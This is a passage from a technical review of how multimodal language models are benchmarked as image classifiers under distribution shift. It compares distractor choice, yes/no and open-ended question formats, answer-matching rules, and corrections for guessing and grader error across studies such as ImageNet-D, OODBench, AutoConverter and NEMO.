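With random distractors, the four models are within 0.4 points of each other, and LLaVA-OneVision looks as good as GPT-4o. With the full list, they are 32 points apart. A four-option test with random distractors is therefore almost useless for ranking these models as classifiers.

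GPT-4o scores 9 points lower with confusion-based distractors than with random ones, and LLaVA-OneVision scores 19 points lower. The paper's summary reports a drop of 10 to 15 points, which is narrower than the range in its results. For every model, the confusion-based distractors are much harder than the BERT distractors.

BERT does worse because it compares only names, not images. This works well for "computer keyboard", where it selects "typewriter keyboard", "keyboard space bar" and "laptop computer", all of which could plausibly fool a model. But for "lens cap" it selects "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". These share a word with the right answer, but hardly anyone would mistake a lens cap for a shower cap. A better distractor would be something that appears in the same photographs, such as a camera. A confusion matrix can capture such pairs because it records mistakes on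 actual images.

A confusion matrix may not supply enough wrong options for every class. EVA-02 gets about 90% of the validation images right, which leaves an average of five mistakes per class. Some classes will have fewer than three different confusions, so an evaluator needs a rule for filling the remaining places. It is also better to take the matrix from a classifier that isn't in the comparison, since the distractors are chosen to match that classifier's own mistakes.

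Even with distractors drawn from EVA-02's confusions, GPT-4o scores 16 points higher than with the full list. This is partly because three distractors can't include every class that a model might confuse with the correct one. Mislabeled images also contribute. On 55 of the 625 images, or 8.8%, the annotators found valid ImageNet labels but rejected the original one. With the full list, a model can name the object in such an image correctly and be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the original label. In the multiple-choice test, the valid label is missing from the options, so the model picks the original label as the least bad choice and gets credit. When Kisel and colleagues offered the corrected and original labels together, with random distractors, GPT-4o agreed with the original only 91.8% of the time, down from 99.6%. Adding other valid labels to the options lowered the score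 almost as much as using three carefully chosen wrong ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

Liu and colleagues found that similar distractors lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while Kisel and colleagues found that even BERT distractors lowered it by 4 to 11 points. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. A set of 25 random distractors fairly often includes a confusable class by chance, so Qwen2-VL had already lost 2 points before BERT distractors replaced the random ones. Its accuracy falls by 4.4 points in total from four random options to 26 similar ones. Replacing the random distractors almost doubled its error rate, from 2.6% to 4.9%.

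That doesn't explain why Qwen2-VL scored 95.1% with 25 BERT distractors while Qwen3-VL, a newer and much larger model, scored 93.1% with three. The 25 nearest names include the three nearest, so under the fixed-score model a question with 25 must be at least as hard as one with three. Some other difference between the studies must be involved. It could be the images, since Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals and used one image per class, or it could be the wording of the class names or the way each team computed the BERT vectors. Neither study separates these possibilities.

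Kisel and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues ran their test only once and gave no confidence intervals. This objection is fairly weak, because Liu's team drew the letter of the correct answer and the random distractors separately for each of 50,000 images, so lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out. At an accuracy of 97%, the sampling error is below 0.2 points. The objection to the choice of distractors is stronger, because a test that selects them using only BERT will underestimate how much visually similar options matter.

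### What happens to the shift gap

Random options push every score towards 100%, which also brings the scores for original and shifted images closer together. Suppose that, with the full list, a model gets 25% of photographs and 50% of sketches wrong, and that for each error five wrong classes outscore the true one. The shift gap is 25 points. By the formula, it shrinks to 3 points with 26 random options and to less than half a point with four, even though the model is no better at recognising sketches.

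Liu and colleagues' results on ImageNet-V2 fit this pattern. With 26 random options, the largest drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 among ten multimodal language models was 1.2 points. Recht and colleagues found drops of 11 to 14 points for classifiers choosing from the full list of labels. Four of the ten models did better on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, including LLaVA-1.5, which scored 78.4% on ImageNet-V2 and 76.3% on ImageNet.

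The class names may have made the ImageNet-V2 questions easier. An appendix to the paper lists the food-related classes in both datasets, and "barracouta", "coho" and "ice lolly" in the ImageNet list appear as "snoek fish", "silver salmon" and "popsicle" in the ImageNet-V2 list. If the answer options used these names, they were plainer for ImageNet-V2, which could hide part of a real drop in accuracy. Using one set of names for both datasets would rule this out.

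The losses were much larger on ObjectNet. Qwen2-VL scored 86.9%, which is 10.5 points below its ImageNet score, and LLaVA-OneVision scored 88.0%, a loss of 6 points. ObjectNet's photographs are harder, but its class list is also shorter, which changes how often a confusable class appears among the options. If exactly one wrong class outscores the true one, 25 random distractors include it 2.5% of the time with 1,000 classes and 8% of the time with ObjectNet's 313. But a shorter list, such as ImageNet-R's, may not contain the confusable class. Whether the two effects cancel depends on the classes, so the distractors for the original and shifted images should come from the same list.

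Harder distractors keep scores away from the ceiling, so a gap in accuracy between photographs and sketches can show. But distractors chosen from EVA-02's confusion matrix reflect mistakes made on photographs. Sketches have no color and little texture, so a model might confuse a drawing of an orange with a ball, a mistake that would be rare with photographs. The distractors would then be too easy for the sketches, and the measured gap would be too small. One remedy is to combine confusions from photographs and sketches into a single set of distractors for each class, and use that set for both.

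### ImageNet-D: two options and selected failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used two-option multiple-choice questions to test multimodal language models on synthetic pictures of objects in unusual settings, materials and textures.

The image generator Stable Diffusion drew objects from 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. It drew each object against 468 backgrounds, with 47 textures and in 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". Most of the images were easy for CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, which classified about 94% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

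The team then kept only the images that four models all got wrong. Three of the models were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was a supervised ResNet-50. Human checkers removed images that did not show the intended object clearly. This left 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background.

The prompt for the multimodal language models asked for the main object and gave two options, the correct class and the wrong class with the highest CLIP ViT-L/14 confidence. Since CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified every image in the set, the wrong option was always the class CLIP had predicted. The template in the paper puts the correct class first. If every prompt used that order, a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%.

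MiniGPT-4, a multimodal language model from 2023, scored 88.8% on ImageNet and 72.0% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 16.8 points. LLaVA fell by 29.7 points, from 79.3% to 49.7%. The supervised classifier ResNet-101 fell by 55.0 points, and CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not used for the selection, fell by 46.1. These differences don't establish that multimodal language models are far more robust, because a model that guesses between two options scores 50%, while a classifier that guesses from its class list scores close to zero, so MiniGPT-4's score started much closer to chance.

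### Correcting for guessing

A standard correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among the $K$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{acc} = k + \frac{1-k}{K}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\text{acc} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

For two options, $k = 2 \cdot \text{acc} - 1$. MiniGPT-4's accuracies of 88.8% and 72.0% become 77.5% and 43.9%, so its drop is about 34 points rather than 17. The table applies the correction to four models, assuming that the ImageNet questions also had two options each.

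| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop | Drop after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% | 17.1 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.8% | 64.8% | 21.1 | 42.1 |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 29.7 | 59.3 |

LLaVA's corrected drop is larger than ResNet-101's. MiniGPT-4's is still smaller than either classifier's, but the gap is much narrower than in the raw figures.

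With two options, the correction doubles every gap and every margin of error, and it never changes which model comes first. It also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly. ImageNet-D breaks this assumption because the wrong option is the incorrect class that CLIP scored highest, and other models may well favour it too. On the images that vary the object's material, LLaVA scored 36.3%, well below chance, and the correction gives it an impossible knowledge share of −27%. LLaVA must have favoured the wrong option. The correction treats all its correct answers as possible luck, so it understates what the model can recognise when the wrong option is less misleading.

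The correction also can't separate the effect of the shift from the effect of selecting hard images. Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that their chosen models got wrong. MiniGPT-4 scored 65.2% on these photographs, LLaVA 41.4% and CLIP ViT-B/16 11.1%, all lower than on ImageNet-D. Selecting images that other models got wrong can therefore produce a drop of this size without any change in the type of picture, so the drop on ImageNet-D can't be attributed to strange backgrounds or materials.

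Selection by CLIP could also put models that depend on CLIP at a disadvantage. LLaVA-1.5 processes images with a CLIP ViT-L encoder, and both the pictures and the wrong options were selected using a close relative of that encoder. Yet its drop is almost the same as MiniGPT-4's, which suggests that any extra penalty is small compared with other differences between the models.

### Distractors written by a language model

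AutoConverter, released in 2025, uses GPT-4o to turn open-ended questions about images into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o first proposes wrong options based on five kinds of mistake, including misreading the picture, faulty reasoning and misunderstanding a concept. It then reviews them, picks the three most difficult, checks that only one option is correct and rewrites the question if necessary.

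AutoConverter's questions are at least as hard as questions written by people. On five existing datasets with human-written distractors, models scored about the same or lower when AutoConverter supplied the distractors instead. The choice of GPT-4o to write the questions doesn't seem to matter much. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote them instead, the rankings of 18 models from the three sets of questions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90.

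The developers also checked whether the conversion preserves the differences between models. As a reference, they had a language model grade the answers to the original open-ended questions. Scores on the multiple-choice versions correlated with this reference at 0.85 on VQAv2, 0.71 on OKVQA and 0.97 on VizWiz. When a simple matching rule graded the open-ended answers, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. For example, the rule marked "On his chin" wrong because the expected answer was "chin".

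This is good evidence that well-made multiple-choice questions can rank models in roughly the same order as open-ended ones. It is weaker evidence about shift gaps, since two tests can rank models identically while one shows a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 2. Also, the reference is a language model's judgment, and the datasets contain questions about pictures and include no ImageNet shift sets.

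The order of the options had little effect in the developers' tests. They shuffled the options twice in their combined benchmark, which draws on 20 datasets. GPT-4o scored 80.8% in the original order and 81.0% and 80.3% after shuffling, and the scores of the five other models they tested changed by even less. These results are reassuring for average scores on four-option questions, but they do not rule out a preference for certain letters on individual questions.

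An evaluator could use the same approach for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, but would need to restrict the distractors to names on the class list. Otherwise the language model might offer "terrier" as a wrong option for a Norfolk terrier. Some errors will still remain. Even among the questions that AutoConverter rated most likely to be correct, 5% contained a mistake, and about half of those mistakes came from the original datasets. A similar error rate would obscure the differences between the best models when the distractors are random, because those models score above 99%. It matters less with harder distractors, but a person still needs to check a sample of the questions.

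### Yes/no questions

Another way to limit the answers is to ask about one class at a time. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with about 40,000 yes/no questions. For each pairing of an image with a class, the model gets two questions with opposite answers: "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?" A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

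The images come from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two of street scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. Lin and colleagues selected the difficult items using CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a class name fits an image. Each model flags an item if its score for the class is below a threshold or if another class scores higher. The hard split contains the items that both models flag, and the simple split contains those that only one flags. People then checked samples of the results.

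GPT-4o answered 92.0% of questions correctly on unflagged items, 73.4% on the simple split and 65.1% on the hard split. Correcting for guessing doubles its drop from unflagged to hard items, from 27 points to 54. Lin and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that is zero for guessing. It falls from 0.84 on unflagged items to 0.30 on hard ones, almost exactly matching the corrected accuracies, so an evaluator who reports it for balanced yes/no questions hardly needs the correction.

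As in ImageNet-D, much of the difficulty comes from how the cases were selected. The hard split consists of cases that were difficult for two image-text models, and many of the objects are small or in the background of an ordinary photograph. This makes the split closer to a test of whether models overlook objects than to a test on drawings or renditions.

The paired questions also can't detect a model that assumes every object it is asked about is in the picture. By Lin and colleagues' definition, the object in a flagged item is always present, so the right answers are always "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and such a model would get both right. To detect it, the evaluator also has to ask about absent classes, and choosing those classes raises the same problem as choosing distractors.

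Small changes to the prompt's wording can also affect accuracy. When Lin and colleagues added an instruction to work through the image step by step, GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged items fell from 92.0% to 78.1%, while Gemini's accuracy on the hard split rose from 63.5% to 73.5%.

Replacing a 1,000-class classification task with yes/no questions would also require 1,000 questions per image, and several of the answers might be "yes". Yes/no questions are more useful for checking specific pairs of classes that a model seems to confuse on shifted images.

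## Open-ended questions and how answers are matched to labels

Open-ended questions need no class list or distractors, so the prompts are short. They also resemble ordinary use, where people ask what a picture shows without offering options, but the answers are harder to grade.

### Five rules, five answers

Suppose the image is a cartoon of a hen in a farmyard, the label is "hen", and five models reply "Hen", "A cartoon of a hen", "A female chicken", "A rooster in a kitchen" and "A bird". A person would accept the first three and reject the fourth. The fifth is true but more general than the label, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether such answers count.

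Below, $a$ is the answer and $y$ the label, both in lower case and without punctuation.

Exact match accepts an answer only if $a = y$. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, though it can when two classes share a name. ImageNet has a bird class and a machine class both called "crane", so a model that confused the two would still get credit. Exact match rejects correct answers much more often. For example, it rejects "a cartoon of a hen" when the label is "hen" because of the extra words.

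The second rule accepts an answer if it contains the label. Zhang and colleagues graded this way, which lets models answer in whole sentences. If the implementation also matches letters inside words, it accepts "A rooster in a kitchen" for the label "hen", because "kitchen" contains those letters. Matching only whole words prevents this error, but "trash can" still passes for the label "can", as Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) describe in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*. They also show that the rule wrongly rejects "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog". The rule therefore becomes stricter as labels get longer.

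An evaluator can extend the second rule with a synonym list, a set $S(y)$ of acceptable names for each class, and accept any answer that contains one of them. With "female chicken" on the list, the third answer passes. The rule still rejects any synonym the evaluator didn't think of, while a list that is too broad accepts answers it should reject. Adding "chicken" would catch a common reply, but the word also fits a rooster, so a model could be marked correct without telling the two classes apart.

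The nearest-name rule compares vectors from a text encoder $e$ and predicts the closest name in the candidate set $C$:

$$\hat{y}(a) = \arg\max_{c \in C} \cos\big(e(a), e(c)\big).$$

The answer is correct if $\hat{y}(a) = y$. This rule handles synonyms without a list, but it assigns a class even to answers that don't identify one. If "a bird" is matched to "hen" for an image of a hen, the model gets credit for a vague answer. A false reject occurs if the encoder places "a female chicken" closer to "rooster" than to "hen".

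Under the last rule, a language model judges whether the answer matches the label, usually from the text alone, without the image. It can handle synonyms, long sentences and odd phrasing, but its standard for general answers may be inconsistent. The judge that Conti and colleagues used accepted "food" for a caprese salad but rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone. Both answers are true but more general than the label, so one of the verdicts is wrong whether or not the evaluator wants to accept general answers.

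The table applies the rules to the five answers. The containment rule here ignores word boundaries, and the synonym list contains "hen" and "female chicken" as whole words. The last two columns show expected results, since the actual results depend on the encoder or the judge.

| Answer | Exact match | Label contained | Synonym list | Nearest name | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
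| A cartoon of a hen | reject | accept | accept | probably accept | probably accept |
| A female chicken | reject | reject | accept | probably accept | probably accept |
| A rooster in a kitchen | reject | accept | reject | probably reject | probably reject |
| A bird | reject | reject | reject | uncertain | uncertain |

Exact match gives a score of 20%. The next two rules both give 60%, but they accept different answers. Two rules with the same average accuracy can therefore score individual images differently, and these differences may be concentrated in one kind of image.

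### Stanford Cars: a failure made by the rule

Stanford Cars has 8,041 test photographs in 196 classes. Its labels give the make, model and year, as in "Audi TT Hatchback 2011". When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo what the photographs showed, it scored 0.1%. When they listed the 196 names in the prompt, it scored 58.2%. None of the ten multimodal language models they tested exceeded 0.3% on the open question.

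The reason is the containment rule, which counts "A silver Audi TT" as wrong because it doesn't contain the full label. Nearly anything a car expert might say would also count as wrong, since few people would volunteer the body style and the year in that order.

Matching does not account for the whole 58-point difference, because the list also narrows the model's choices to the possible cars. GPT-4 also scored higher with a list on datasets with much shorter labels, rising from 51.0% to 79.9% on Flowers102 and from 61.0% to 94.2% on Caltech101. Regrading the open-ended answers by hand would separate the two effects.

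A score of zero on Stanford Cars is a poor measure of recognition, though Zhang and colleagues present the low scores as evidence that these models classify badly. In their paper, BLIP2-2.7B scored 0.0% on the open question but 69.2% when the team ranked the 196 names by likelihood, with guidance. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 0.0% to 48.8% in the same way. Its replies to the open question never contained the full label, but LLaVA-1.5's internal features distinguish the cars well. A linear classifier the team trained on those features identified 82.8% of the cars.

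A rule this strict would also hide how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift. A model that scores 0.1% on photographs can lose at most 0.1 percentage points on drawings. The effect is milder on ImageNet because its class names are shorter than those of Stanford Cars.

### Thirteen models and four metrics

Conti and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of grading methods. They asked 13 openly available models, from families including Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and LLaVA, "What type of object is in this image?" and let them answer freely. The ten datasets cover everyday objects (Caltech101), scenes (SUN397), textures, human actions, satellite images, flowers, dishes, pets, cars and aircraft. They do not include ImageNet or any of its shift sets.

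They graded every answer in four ways. Text inclusion is the containment rule. Llama inclusion uses a language model as judge, in this case Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The other two metrics measure how close the answer is to the label in the embedding space of Sentence-BERT, a text encoder. Semantic similarity compares the label with the whole answer, while concept similarity splits the answer into parts and takes the closest one:

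$$\text{SS} = \cos\big(e(a), e(y)\big), \qquad \text{CS} = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{parts}(a)} \cos\big(e(p), e(y)\big).$$

If the answer is "a photo of an elephant in the room" and the label is "elephant", concept similarity can use only the word "elephant". Neither similarity measures accuracy, because both compare the answer only with the correct label and not with the other classes. For example, the answer "rooster" would score well for the label "hen".

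For comparison, the team adapted CLIP to the open-ended task in two ways. CLIP retrieval searches a large database for the caption that best fits the image and returns it as the answer. CaSED, an earlier method, also retrieves captions, but extracts candidate class names from them and picks one. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

| Metric | Best of the 13 models | CLIP retrieval | CaSED | Models ahead of both |
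|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inclusion | 24.6 (Qwen2-VL 2B) | 19.1 | 14.9 | 3 of 13 |
| Llama inclusion | 60.3 (Qwen2-VL 7B) | 33.2 | 38.2 | 13 of 13 |
| Semantic similarity | 40.0 (Qwen2-VL 2B) | 37.3 | 50.2 | 0 of 13 |
| Concept similarity | 59.2 (Qwen2-VL 2B) | 56.0 | 50.9 | 5 of 13 |

Whether multimodal language models beat retrieval therefore depends on the metric. All 13 models score above both baselines when graded by the judge, but none does in semantic similarity. Conti and colleagues attribute CaSED's lead in semantic similarity to its short answers. Extra words move the vector of the whole answer away from the label's, even when the answer is right. The models' scores support this explanation. On the two datasets of common objects and scenes, InternVL2 8B beats LLaVA-OneVision 7B by 21.2 points when graded by the judge but trails it by 7.9 in semantic similarity.

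CLIP and SigLIP, choosing from the full list of class names, had average accuracies of 67.9% and 76.5%. The models' text-inclusion scores look much worse beside these figures, but on Stanford Cars all 13 models scored 0.1% or less by text inclusion, as GPT-4 had, and two datasets with very long or technical labels pull the average down.

The judge's scores have the opposite problem. On Stanford Cars, LLaVA-OneVision 7B never produced a full label, and its answers were far from the labels in concept similarity (35.4). Yet the judge marked 84.4% of them correct, above CLIP's 76.2% accuracy with the full list of labels. CLIP retrieval returned captions much closer to the labels (61.5), but the judge marked only 10.4% of them correct. Most likely, the model kept giving general answers such as "car", which the judge accepted, while retrieval named specific cars and was often wrong.

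A further test fits this explanation. Conti and colleagues replaced "object" in the question with "car", which invites more specific answers. LLaVA-OneVision 7B's concept similarity on Stanford Cars rose by 22.3 points, but its judge score fell by 8.7. Idefics2, another of the 13 models, lost 37.3 points on the judge score when they asked for the type of aircraft, although its text inclusion rose slightly. An evaluator who chose prompts by this judge's scores would therefore have kept the "object" prompt, which produced vaguer answers.

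The judge may not be consistently lenient either. No model was marked correct on six of the nearly 1,200 labels, and two of those six, "birman" and "egyptian mau", are cat breeds. Either no model answered "cat" for these breeds, or the judge marked that answer wrong. Conti and colleagues report no check of the judge against human graders. A larger judge with clear instructions on how to grade general answers might well do better.

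They also tested commercial models on some of the datasets, where which model scored higher depended on the metric. Qwen2.5-VL 7B led Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.0 to 39.0 with text inclusion, but Claude led 77.3 to 71.5 with the judge.

### What kinds of mistakes the answers contain

The metrics disagree in informative ways, so Conti and colleagues combined two of them to sort the answers. The judge determines whether an answer is correct, and a concept similarity threshold of 0.6, which they call arbitrary, separates specific answers from generic ones.

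| Judge's verdict | Similarity above 0.6 | Similarity below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Specific: "pug" for a pug | Generic: "dog" for a pug |
| Wrong | Specific: "pomeranian" for a pug | Generic: "sofa" for a dalmatian |

"Generic" is a loose term here, since it covers specific words like "sofa" that are far from "dalmatian" in the embedding space. The judge's errors also affect the sorting, so the boundary between correct and wrong answers is less certain than it appears in the table.

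The sorting still helps to show how a change of prompt affects answers. Naming the domain ("What type of flower is in this image?") raised the share of correct and specific answers by an average of about 9 points across the 13 models, though changes for individual models ranged from almost nothing to 29 points. On the aircraft dataset, this prompt raised Qwen2-VL 7B's text inclusion from 1.4% to 39.6% and reduced the smaller Qwen2-VL 2B's lead over the 7B model from 24 points to 8. Adding only "Be specific" lowered the share of correct and specific answers for nine of the 13 models.

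ImageNet covers so many kinds of object that naming an image's domain in the question would give away part of the answer. The wording still matters for shift sets, because a model asked what type of object is in a painting may reasonably answer "a painting". If the prompt asks what is depicted instead, the evaluator should use the same wording for the photographs.

Confusions between similar classes, such as a euphonium and a trombone, were harder to remove. Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of correct and specific answers by 3.5 to 8 points for the five InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL models tested. Switching to their successors, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, raised it by 6.6 points on average. The switch also raised the share of wrong but specific answers by 3.7 points.

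In many of the remaining mistakes, the model probably named something that was in the picture but wasn't the labelled object. The team ran RAM++, a model that tags everything it detects in a picture, on the same images. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model tested and the dataset, closely matched one of the tags.

### Open-ended answers matched by embedding

Kisel and colleagues applied the nearest-name rule to open-ended answers on their 31,250 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table compares the results with those from the full-list format, using ImageNet's original labels. The remapped column shows results after applying the same rule to out-of-list answers.

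| Model | Full list, strict | Full list, remapped | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision scores 18.6 points higher without the list of 1,000 names than with it under strict scoring, and Qwen3-VL scores 4.9 points higher. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 score 4.5 and 4.9 points lower without it. The remapped column is the fairer comparison because it uses embeddings on both sides, and each model's difference has the same direction there.

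PaliGemma 2, which can't take the full list, scored 37.1% in the open-ended format. It received only its standard captioning instruction, not the detailed prompt the other models got, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models usually do better when given the list of class names. Kisel and colleagues attribute that result to string matching. This is plausible, since a containment rule penalises open-ended answers far more than answers copied from a list. But Kisel and colleagues didn't grade their own open-ended answers by string matching, which would have tested the explanation directly. The earlier pattern also wasn't universal. Under the same containment rule, BLIP2-2.7B scored 46.9% on Caltech101 without the list and 22.3% with the names in random order.

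The text encoder affects the result nearly as much as the format does. Kisel and colleagues tried Sentence-BERT, Qwen3-Embedding-8B (a large general-purpose encoder), and the text encoder of SigLIP 2. They used each with and without templating, the standard CLIP practice of averaging over template phrases.

| Encoder | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 55.7% | 51.9% | 57.7% | 64.1% |
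| Sentence-BERT, templated | 56.6% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 67.4% |
| SigLIP 2, templated | 62.0% | 58.9% | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 57.6% | 53.7% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, templated | 62.0% | 59.2% | 68.7% | 70.3% |

The answers in each column are fixed, so scores within a column differ only because of how answers are matched to labels. Qwen3-VL's accuracy varies by 11 points, and with Qwen3-Embedding, templating alone changes it by more than 9. LLaVA-OneVision scores above its strict full-list result with every encoder, but Qwen3-VL exceeds its own strict full-list result (63.9%) only with the two highest-scoring options. The finding that Qwen3-VL does better without a list therefore depends on the encoder.

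Kisel and colleagues report each model's results with the encoder that gave it the highest open-ended accuracy on the test images themselves. This makes little difference for three of the four models, whose two best encoders are within 0.6 points of each other, but for Qwen3-VL the choice makes a difference of 2.9 points. Using one fixed templated encoder for all models, or choosing it on separate images, would avoid the problem. In a robustness test, the encoder must also stay the same for original and shifted images.

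### Example answers in the prompt

In their open-ended prompt, Kisel and colleagues ask the model for the most specific label that fits the dominant object and give four examples: "golden retriever puppy", "1950s red convertible", "blue morpho butterfly" and "ceramic coffee mug with floral pattern". They also tell the model to avoid terms like "dog" or "car" when more detail is visible.

The examples in the prompt mention age, color, period and material, which most class names don't include. An exact match would reject all such answers, so this prompt makes sense only with a more tolerant matching rule. The extra detail can also mislead an encoder, since "ceramic coffee mug with floral pattern" partly fits a flowerpot or a vase. Kisel and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the examples, so the examples' effect on accuracy is unknown.

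The prompt also instructs the model to describe the appearance of an object it can't identify, for example as an "abstract metal sculpture". This example could cause trouble on shifted images such as those in ImageNet-R, which include pictures of sculptures. A model that follows it might name the sculpture and leave out the animal it represents. An evaluator could replace the example or state that the answer should name the thing depicted.

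### The same images in three formats

Most evidence about question format comes from ordinary photographs. *NEMO*, a small benchmark, is an exception because it uses three question formats with both original and altered images. Li, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected ten web photographs for each of 45 kinds of fruit, then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to produce ten more of each in an unnatural color, such as a blue mango. This gave them 450 original and 450 altered images. People checked the altered images to make sure the fruit was still recognizable.

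Every image comes with three questions. The open question asks for the name of the object. The multiple-choice question offers the correct fruit and three distractors. The "unsolvable" question offers three wrong names, which can include non-fruits such as "egg", and a correct fourth option, "all other options are incorrect". For the last two questions, the team rotated the options through all four positions and averaged the results.

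The table gives the loss of accuracy from original to altered images, in percentage points, for people and for five of the 26 models.

| | Open | Multiple choice | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 21.7 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.2 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| Cambrian-1-34B | 9.7 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 24.4 | 33.3 | 6.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49.6 | 13.0 | 7.0 |

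The question format changes which models look robust. InstructBLIP-7B has the largest gap of the 26 models on open questions and the smallest on multiple choice. GPT-4o loses more than Gemini on the first two formats and far less on the third.

Several of the small gaps occur because accuracy was already low on the original photographs and had less room to fall. InstructBLIP-7B answered only 57.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on the originals. LLaVA-NeXT-110B got 85.5% on multiple choice but only 16.2% on the unsolvable questions on the originals, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because it tended to name an object instead of rejecting the options. Shift gaps can also shrink when accuracy is near 100%.

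GPT-4o is the more instructive case because it recognized the originals well in every format (90.9%, 99.3% and 84.2%). Guessing explains part of the difference between its open and multiple-choice gaps. With four options, the standard correction for guessing divides the multiple-choice gap by 0.75, which raises it from 21.7 points to 28.9. The remaining 6 points or so could come from the help that the options give, the grading of the open answers, or both.

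Li and colleagues graded most models by extracting a word or option from the reply and comparing it with the correct answer. Cambrian-1 and MiniGPT-4 tend to write whole sentences, so GPT-4o judged their replies instead. Cambrian-1-34B's gap of only 9.7 points on open questions and GPT-4o's gap of 34.7 points therefore come from different matching rules and aren't strictly comparable. The judge can't fully explain Cambrian-1-34B's small gap, though, because the three smaller Cambrian-1 models were graded the same way and lost 23 to 27 points.

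NEMO also changes more than color. The originals are photographs and the altered images are synthetic, so a model that handles synthetic images poorly would show a gap even if it ignored color. People also lost about 9 points on open questions, which suggests that some altered fruits are ambiguous. NEMO is good evidence that format changes the size of a gap, but the amounts may not carry over to ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

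### Checking a matching rule by hand

An evaluator who wants to measure a shift gap with open-ended questions needs to know how often the matching rule is wrong on each set of images. Let $p$ be the accuracy that a careful human grader would report, $\beta$ the share of correct answers that the rule rejects, and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$m = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

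If the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for original and shifted images, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1 - \alpha - \beta$. The rule then slightly understates every gap, but comparisons between models with the same error rates remain fair.

The matching rule can distort the measured gap more when its error rates differ between the two image sets. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of photographs and 60% of sketches, a true gap of 20 points. The rule accepts 2% of wrong answers on both sets and rejects 5% of correct answers about photographs. If it also rejects 5% of correct answers about sketches, the measured gap is 18.6 points. If it rejects 15% of them, because the model adds "a drawing of" or describes the style, the measured gap is 24.6 points.

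Each rule makes more errors on shifted images, for different reasons. Exact match marks an answer wrong if it mentions the medium. An encoder may give more weight to the words "embroidered" or "tattoo" than to the animal. If a plush polar bear is labeled as the living animal and the model answers "teddy bear", the nearest name is ImageNet's own teddy bear class, so the answer counts as wrong. A judge may or may not count a toy hen as a hen.

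To measure these errors, the evaluator draws a random sample of answers from the original images and another of the same size from the shift set. Pooling the two would hide any difference in error rates between them. People judge whether each answer names the labelled class, following a written policy on answers more general than the label and on toys, drawings and other renditions. They should see the image and the label but not the matching rule's result, and two people should grade at least part of the sample independently to show how often humans disagree. Models phrase their answers differently, so each model needs its own samples.

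The comparison yields $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each set, and solving the equation above for $p$ gives a corrected accuracy:

$$p = \frac{m - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

A simpler method uses only the net error. If the rule gives the model an accuracy 4 points lower than the human graders do on the sample, the evaluator adds 4 points to the accuracy the rule gives on the full set.

If the rule and the graders disagree on 10% of answers, 500 graded answers per set give the correction a margin of error of about 2.8 points at 95% confidence. The gap combines two such corrections, so its margin is about 3.9 points. With 2,000 answers per set, the margin on the gap falls to about 2 points. That is acceptable for a gap of 20 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but too large to resolve the 1-point differences that separate some models on ImageNet-V2.

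Improving the matching rule first is worthwhile because a rule that makes fewer mistakes requires fewer graded answers. The evaluator can read a preliminary sample of answers and then add missing synonyms, remove phrases such as "a drawing of" before matching, or rewrite the judge's instructions. The sample should include answers about shifted images, because a rule tuned only on photographs will fit the way models describe photographs. The evaluator has to measure the final error rates on new answers, since the rule was adjusted to the first ones.

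## Label granularity and images with more than one correct label

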